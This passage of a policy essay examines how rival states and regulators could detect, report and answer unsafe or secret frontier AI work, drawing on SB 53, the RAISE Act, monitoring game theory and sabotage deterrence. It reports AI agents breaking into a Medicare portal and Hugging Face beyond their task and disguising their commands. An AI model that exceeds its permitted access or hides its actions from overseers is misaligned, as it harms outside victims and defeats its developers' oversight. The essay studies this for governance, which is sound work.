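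In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review billions of training and test runs.

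OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

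OpenAI's account also changed. Its email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the Australian minister repeated this on 18 September. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 29 September that the model had accessed credentials, and that its models had also entered systems at three other Australian agencies. Officials who relied on the first notice would have underestimated the breach.

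Hugging Face shortened the delay in its case by detecting the attack itself. The Medicare timeline does not show that Services Australia noticed anything before OpenAI's email. The speed of a disclosure may therefore reflect how alert the victim was more than how open the developer was.

These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because a table of disclosed incidents omits incidents that are still secret. It also omits failures that never affected an outsider, such as a model deceiving its own developer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. That review may uncover more old incidents.

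### What the law makes companies report

California and New York have passed laws that regulate what happens inside AI companies. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
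| Internal deployment | Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The full assessment, and any public version of it |
| Incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most incidents that cause no death or injury |
| New models | Developers publish a report when they release a model, including its risk assessments if they are large | Models that the developer only uses itself |
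| Whistleblowers | Developers may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Contractors, and reports to the press or a foreign government |

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company violates its framework, but the company decides most of what goes into it.

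It can be hard to tell which companies California's SB 53 covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the law's computing threshold, and only OpenAI counted as a large developer. Other companies may have passed it without saying so, since several no longer publish how much computing they use. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions each year and to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

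The biggest gap is in the definition of an incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

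A California emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI called it "far from clear" whether the attack did. METR found that the agents had disguised some of their commands, so the dispute is probably about whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer therefore has a reasonable legal argument for not reporting such a case.

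Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to provide summaries of internal risk assessments every three months and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review described an earlier version that covered critical failures of technical controls and banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks. The final act uses California's narrower definition of an incident.

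Before a large developer builds or operates a frontier model in New York, it must also file a statement of its identity and, if it is closely held, its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The filing identifies developers to the state and could help outsiders find them, but a company that moved its work elsewhere might not have to file.

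If the Medicare breach had been a reportable incident, California's deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and a 72-hour limit from discovery would have expired on 15 August, almost four weeks before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, and the report would have gone to American state officials, not to Australia.

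Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. This could shorten the first delay and would help with incidents like those in the table. It would help less with a model that sabotages its developer's safety research, since no outside organisation would be involved.

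Even a perfect reporting law would not by itself reassure a rival, because the reports may be confidential. California exempts internal risk summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, it will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it gives a competitor almost no information to use in deciding whether to slow down.

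### What a company insider can safely report

Employees can correct a misleading official account. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and LawAI notes that any employee, not only safety staff, is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the government. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update staff monthly on the complaints they make, and share them with directors every quarter.

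The protection is weaker when a company is doing something dangerous but legal. It covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and the danger must meet the same threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators who test models, so a company could end their contracts for speaking up.

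The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is a small sum for a large developer. But the employee can also sue. If the employee's report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is substantial protection for employees who have the money and patience to sue.

### What rival states could share

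Even these duties may not cover government work. SB 53 excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Staff on a classified project could report a danger to a federal authority, but that authority might be running the project.

Two rival states could still exchange some safety information without revealing how capable their models are. Incident notices are the easiest to share. California's reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A notice between governments could include everything but the field on internal use. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the weakness in the server and what the model had read, which helped the agency fix it without learning how the model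 worked.

Warning the victim of an AI attack shows that the sender has AI capable of it, but the victim might discover that anyway. The sender has much more to lose by reporting an accident that stayed inside its own laboratory. An incident channel is therefore likely to carry warnings about attacks that have crossed a border, but not reports of the near misses that would reveal most about a project's safety.

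Governments could also share test methods while keeping the results secret. Lee and Hedlin suggest a framework from Z.ai and Concordia as a possible template. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models fully, must restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and must hold back red ones until they have been reviewed. Two states could adopt the same zones without revealing which of their models were in each. But a state that knows the exact test questions could train its models to pass, and questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to share.

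Safety techniques are the most valuable thing to share, and there is a Cold War precedent for sharing them. The United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and let the Soviet Union know about them. This was in America's own interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, and the locks would not make Soviet missiles more accurate or powerful.

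Many AI safety techniques are harder to separate from capability than a nuclear lock is. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and better monitoring lets a developer give its agents more freedom. Techniques for protecting weights or detecting a model that has escaped its test environment are closer to the nuclear lock in this respect. It would be sensible to share these first, although a state that shared its security methods would also help its rival keep secrets.

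Sharing safety techniques could also slow the race, because faster progress on safety encourages restraint in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But if danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing remains possible even when safety progresses very fast. Sharing a technique also does not show whether the other side uses it, so Americans could know that Soviet engineers understood the lock without knowing whether they had installed it.

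### Why a state's word is weak evidence

A careless state has almost as much reason as a careful one to say that its project is safe. If an outsider thinks a project has a 50 percent chance of being careful, and careful states always give an assurance while careless ones give it 90 percent of the time, the assurance raises that chance only to 53 percent. An admission that is damaging to the state is more informative. If a careful state is three times as likely as a careless one to report an embarrassing incident that nobody else had noticed, such a report raises the chance from 50 to 75 percent.

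An honest government can also be wrong. The American agency that tests frontier models has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AISI. A government with so little capacity has to trust much of what developers tell it. The Australian briefing on credentials was probably sincere, but it repeated a claim that OpenAI later withdrew.

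Secrecy also shuts out the people who would normally expose a false assurance. Customers have no access to the model, so they cannot attack it to find flaws, and journalists do not know which staff to interview. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons through Biopreparat after promising the world it would not. A state that wants a rival to believe its assurances has to offer something that can be checked, such as access for evaluators or a limit on chips at declared sites.

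### Why existence comes before safety

Evaluators cannot check safety measures at a project they don't know exists, because someone has to grant them access to a model to test, logs to read or staff to question. Scher likewise points out that tests cannot detect a secret advance in capability if development is entirely secret. Verifying that all frontier AI is being developed safely therefore requires knowing that the list of projects is complete.

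If there is a 10 percent chance that an unknown project exists, and an 80 percent chance that such a project would be careless, then there is an 8 percent chance that a careless project exists outside the system. Better tests of known companies cannot reduce that figure because they cover only those companies. They are still worth having, since known companies probably have the most powerful models.

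The case for limiting inputs is that a government that controls the supply of chips restricts every project, including those it doesn't know about. Scher adds two other inputs to limit, methods and models. Good security at a known company also limits hidden projects, which might otherwise steal an AI that can do AI research. He suggests that an agreement might prevent such models from being built, for instance by allowing no more than 5 percent of training data to be computer code.

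Limits on inputs such as chips make a hidden project smaller, but they don't make its team more careful. They might make the team less careful, because developers with few chips will be reluctant to use any on safety tests. The limits also become less effective as training becomes more efficient, and a hidden project can already start from an open-weight model.

### What comes out afterwards

Even if outsiders cannot verify a hidden project's safety measures in advance, they might still learn how it treated safety from a model it released, an accident or a defector.

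Outsiders could test a released model's safeguards, but they would learn much less about how the project had guarded the weights or supervised the model during development. A project that wanted a secret military advantage might release nothing.

Accidents reveal more, but only if someone notices them and works out who was responsible. Hugging Face recognised within days that an AI agent had probably attacked it, but the public confirmation that the agents were OpenAI's came from OpenAI. A hidden project would have strong reasons to stay silent. Its attack might then be impossible to trace, or the victim might not notice it, as happened for 83 days in the Medicare case. Better logs at likely targets would therefore help to expose hidden projects, even though those targets are not involved in AI development.

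An escape proves that a project's controls failed at least once. If no escape is known after a year, the controls may be good, the project may have been lucky, or a victim may have failed to notice.

Outsiders generally have to learn that a hidden project exists before they can check its conduct. A defector is the main exception, because one person can reveal both. Vladimir Pasechnik did this for Biopreparat, but only about 15 years after it began. A defector from an AI project could bring better evidence than memories, because AI workers leave records of everything they read and write. A copy of those records might show exactly what a model did and how its supervisors responded.

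A whistleblower without records might not be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public would dismiss as more hype a claim that an AI can speed up research, but might take seriously a claim that it had caused real harm. In a comment on the essay, one reader recommends bringing research outputs, logs or internal correspondence, and warns that a developer could arrange false leaks in advance so that people ignore a true one. After this exchange, the essay's author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers and advised potential ones to plan what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

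Other measures can supplement limits on inputs. Rewards and asylum for informants, and better detection by potential victims, can expose unknown projects that are careless. These measures work mostly after a project has taken its risks, which may be soon enough for a stolen database but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

| What is hidden | What an outsider can know in advance | What an outsider may learn afterwards |
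|---|---|---|
| A model inside a known company | The company's published safety policy; for some regulators, a summary of its internal risk assessments | What went wrong, often months later and mainly from the company's own records |
| The work of a classified state project | That the state has the means to run it, and what the state chooses to say | What the state admits, a victim detects or an insider reveals |
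| The whole project | At best, a rough upper limit on its size, if inspectors have counted the world's chips well | That something failed, perhaps without knowing who was responsible |

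## Responding to a violation in time

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Breakout is a violator's rapid move from compliance to a decisive advantage, for example by secretly training an AI that gives it military superiority. Nuclear inspectors also work to a deadline, but a country that suffers a nuclear attack may still be able to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals could not retaliate against a state in control of AGI, because that state would dominate them in every field. Such dominance is an assumption, and a smaller advantage would leave rivals more options. If the assumption is roughly right, other states have to respond before breakout is complete, and a violator that expects to finish before they can respond has little reason to fear detection.

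### From violation to response

After a violation, other parties have to detect it, establish who is responsible (attribution), decide what to do, and respond. Attribution can be difficult even if the site is known. A banned training run in a declared data centre could be the work of the government, a company acting without its knowledge, or a foreign customer renting the chips.

Suppose breakout takes six months and detection takes four. If governments then need a month to determine who is responsible and agree on a response, they have one month left to act. Detecting the violation in two months instead would triple that time, while deciding in a day would roughly double it.

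The position is worse if four months is only the average time to detection. If detection happens at random at a constant rate, 37 percent of violations will still be undetected after four months, and 22 percent at breakout.

Governments can save time by choosing responses in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely classified, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. A similar plan could cover treaty violations, but a faster response leaves governments less time to discover that an alarm was false.

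### How much monitoring deters a breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of racing developers to two countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either country can cheat, and the other then has a response window of w months in which discovering the violation still helps.

If a country cheats, monitoring exposes it at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of exposure within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Let C be a country's payoff if both keep the agreement, B its payoff from a breakout that nobody answers, and R its payoff from an open race. A cheat whose rival finds out in time gets R, because the rival resumes development. Cheating does not pay if

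(1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)B ≤ C,

which simplifies to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)].

The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs. But each country pays η for each unit of monitoring, and will not pay more than it gains from avoiding a race. Monitoring therefore cannot exceed (C − R)/η, and an agreement is possible only if the window is at least

ηξ/(C − R).

Gan calls this the critical window. In the main example, C is 2.5, B is 3.2, R is 1 and η is 27, which gives a critical window of 6.89 months. These payoffs assume a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Gan also assumes that strategic control is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains by surviving, and acknowledges that these values are not based on evidence.

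With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely exposure is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

### Why an agreement has a clock

In Gan's main example, one country trails the other by six months but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Most of the follower's progress, 81 percent at first, comes from learning what the leader has done, and the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. Both the six and 12 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

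Gan assumes that the countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to cheat with and catches up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
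| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months, about halfway through the planned pause. A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can fail sooner. A one-year deadline is just adequate at the start, but a follower that begins cheating in month 12 can overtake in less than nine months.

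Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
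| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to a violation because a follower with its own large research programme does not depend on learning from the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement is possible only if monitoring is much cheaper.

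If the countries are already equal, a cheat moves ahead at once, and the question is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Suppose that this lead would take Δ months to build at the start of the pause. With Gan's growth in compute, a country that starts cheating d months into the pause can build it in

12 log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months.

A violator needs only seven months to build a 12-month lead after a one-year pause, and less than four months after a two-year pause. If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement with the example's monitoring cost cannot begin.

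The main example probably makes the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research is equivalent to what could be done with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas Chinese organisations released almost a third of 2025's notable models. The more demanding cases may be more realistic.

But Gan's definition of breakout may exaggerate the danger, because it counts a follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. In the calibration, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then.

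The months in the tables are therefore illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more convincing, but it requires computing capacity to keep growing. In this model, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would not have this time limit. Plan A would pause frontier development for five years from 2035, long enough for growth in computing capacity to have a large effect.

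### Fines, chip embargoes and resumed development

With a month left before breakout, the main responses differ greatly in what they could achieve.

| Response | Likely effect within a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the company | Little, though the threat may deter it beforehand | Does not work against a government's own project |
| Stop chip sales | About 11 percent less compute than otherwise | The violator keeps the chips it has |
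| Resume development | A restarted race, if chips and staff are ready | Brings back the danger that the pause was meant to avoid |
| Sabotage the project | Delay, possibly for months | Could lead to war |

To deter a violation, a fine has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. If a violation would earn a company $1 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 percent, the fine must exceed $2 billion. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the Accord has no fines. The EU's maximum is much larger, at 3 percent of annual revenue. In the last month before breakout, an enforceable order to stop work would be more useful than any fine.

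An embargo works slowly because it stops growth in compute but leaves existing capacity intact. If a violator's compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, then after six months of embargo it has half of what it would have had, and after a year it has a quarter. A country that makes its own chips would lose less. Chips that the violator rents abroad are an exception, since the host country could switch them off the same day.

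Gan's agreement relies on the threat of resuming development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* relies on the same threat when it argues that the prospect of a future race can encourage restraint now. The threat works only if resuming is better for the side making it than staying paused while the other side advances. In Gan's main example, resuming has a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for staying paused.

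The threat is less believable if a race is more dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the underlying scenario, a race from the start has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. Governments that fear a race most may therefore need another response.

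### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could stop a violator without restarting the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state expects this, none should try.

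The name MAIM recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and ultimately to wider hostilities, giving the target several chances to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also favour building data centres in remote places, which would reduce the number of people a strike might kill.

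States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The record is mixed, since North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway.

**Unclear red lines.** A red line is the point at which a state's conduct triggers a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes very late, when breakout may be close. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and contrast gradual automation with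 a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Rivals should have time to respond if it takes years, but if it takes six months, they could have only the single month in the timeline above.

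MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than automated research and would leave more time to respond. But governments would have to hold back AI long before it was clearly dangerous, and give up some of its benefits.

Attackers have to find an AI project before they can sabotage it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might spread training over many sites, put data centres underground or move the work after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that protecting a project takes time and money its owner could have spent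 on research. Their argument is persuasive for today's largest sites, but less so for a project that needs only a few thousand chips.

Even a successful attack may only slow a project down. MIRI notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay is still useful if it gives governments time for another response. The threat of delay is much weaker as a deterrent, because a state that would lose no more from sabotage than from halting voluntarily might as well try. Political scientists at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise this problem. The reply is that repeated attacks add to the violator's losses, reveal how determined it is and can push it towards less dangerous methods.

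Sabotage could lead to escalation, because the target may treat it as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than attack an American data centre. If American officials expect this, the threat of sabotage will not deter them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will remain as a threat.

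Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, so agreed steps and regular communication should make a mistaken attack less likely. This is a good argument for discussing red lines in advance, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage, since a state that prepares to attack its rival's data centres gives the rival a reason to hide them. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to a more verifiable system.

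### Measures that lengthen the window

Governments can also try to slow breakout. Barnett proposes gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, so that a secret project would have few to work with. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years.

The same measure could make an open breakout faster. If a government expelled the inspectors and seized a site with a million H100s, it could complete that run in about two weeks. A large site is also easier to sabotage, which helps deter its owner but leaves the site exposed to an unjustified attack.

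A compliant country could keep idle chips and trained staff in reserve so that it could resume development quickly. In Gan's example, each month saved in restarting adds about four months to the life of the agreement. But the reserve would help its owner cheat as much as it would help it respond to cheating, so it would leave the other side less time to respond. Inspectors could seal and monitor the reserve, although they could not stop a government willing to break the seals openly.

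Slowing the spread of research findings would help too. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader increases the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, increases it only to 13.3 months. But tighter secrecy would also make it harder to share safety research, and sharing it could extend the agreement.

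Two RAND proposals aim to make a breakout less decisive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack early. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, because defences that protect a compliant country's data centres would also protect a violator's.

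Concentrating chips at monitored sites also gives whoever controls those sites power over which companies and countries may use advanced AI. The controller could favour allies or shut out political opponents. If it broke the agreement itself, others might not have enough chips to respond. Governments could reduce this danger by placing the sites in several countries and requiring more than one government to approve large training runs. But if a compliant country needed the violator's approval to resume development, it could spend the last month it had to respond waiting for permission.
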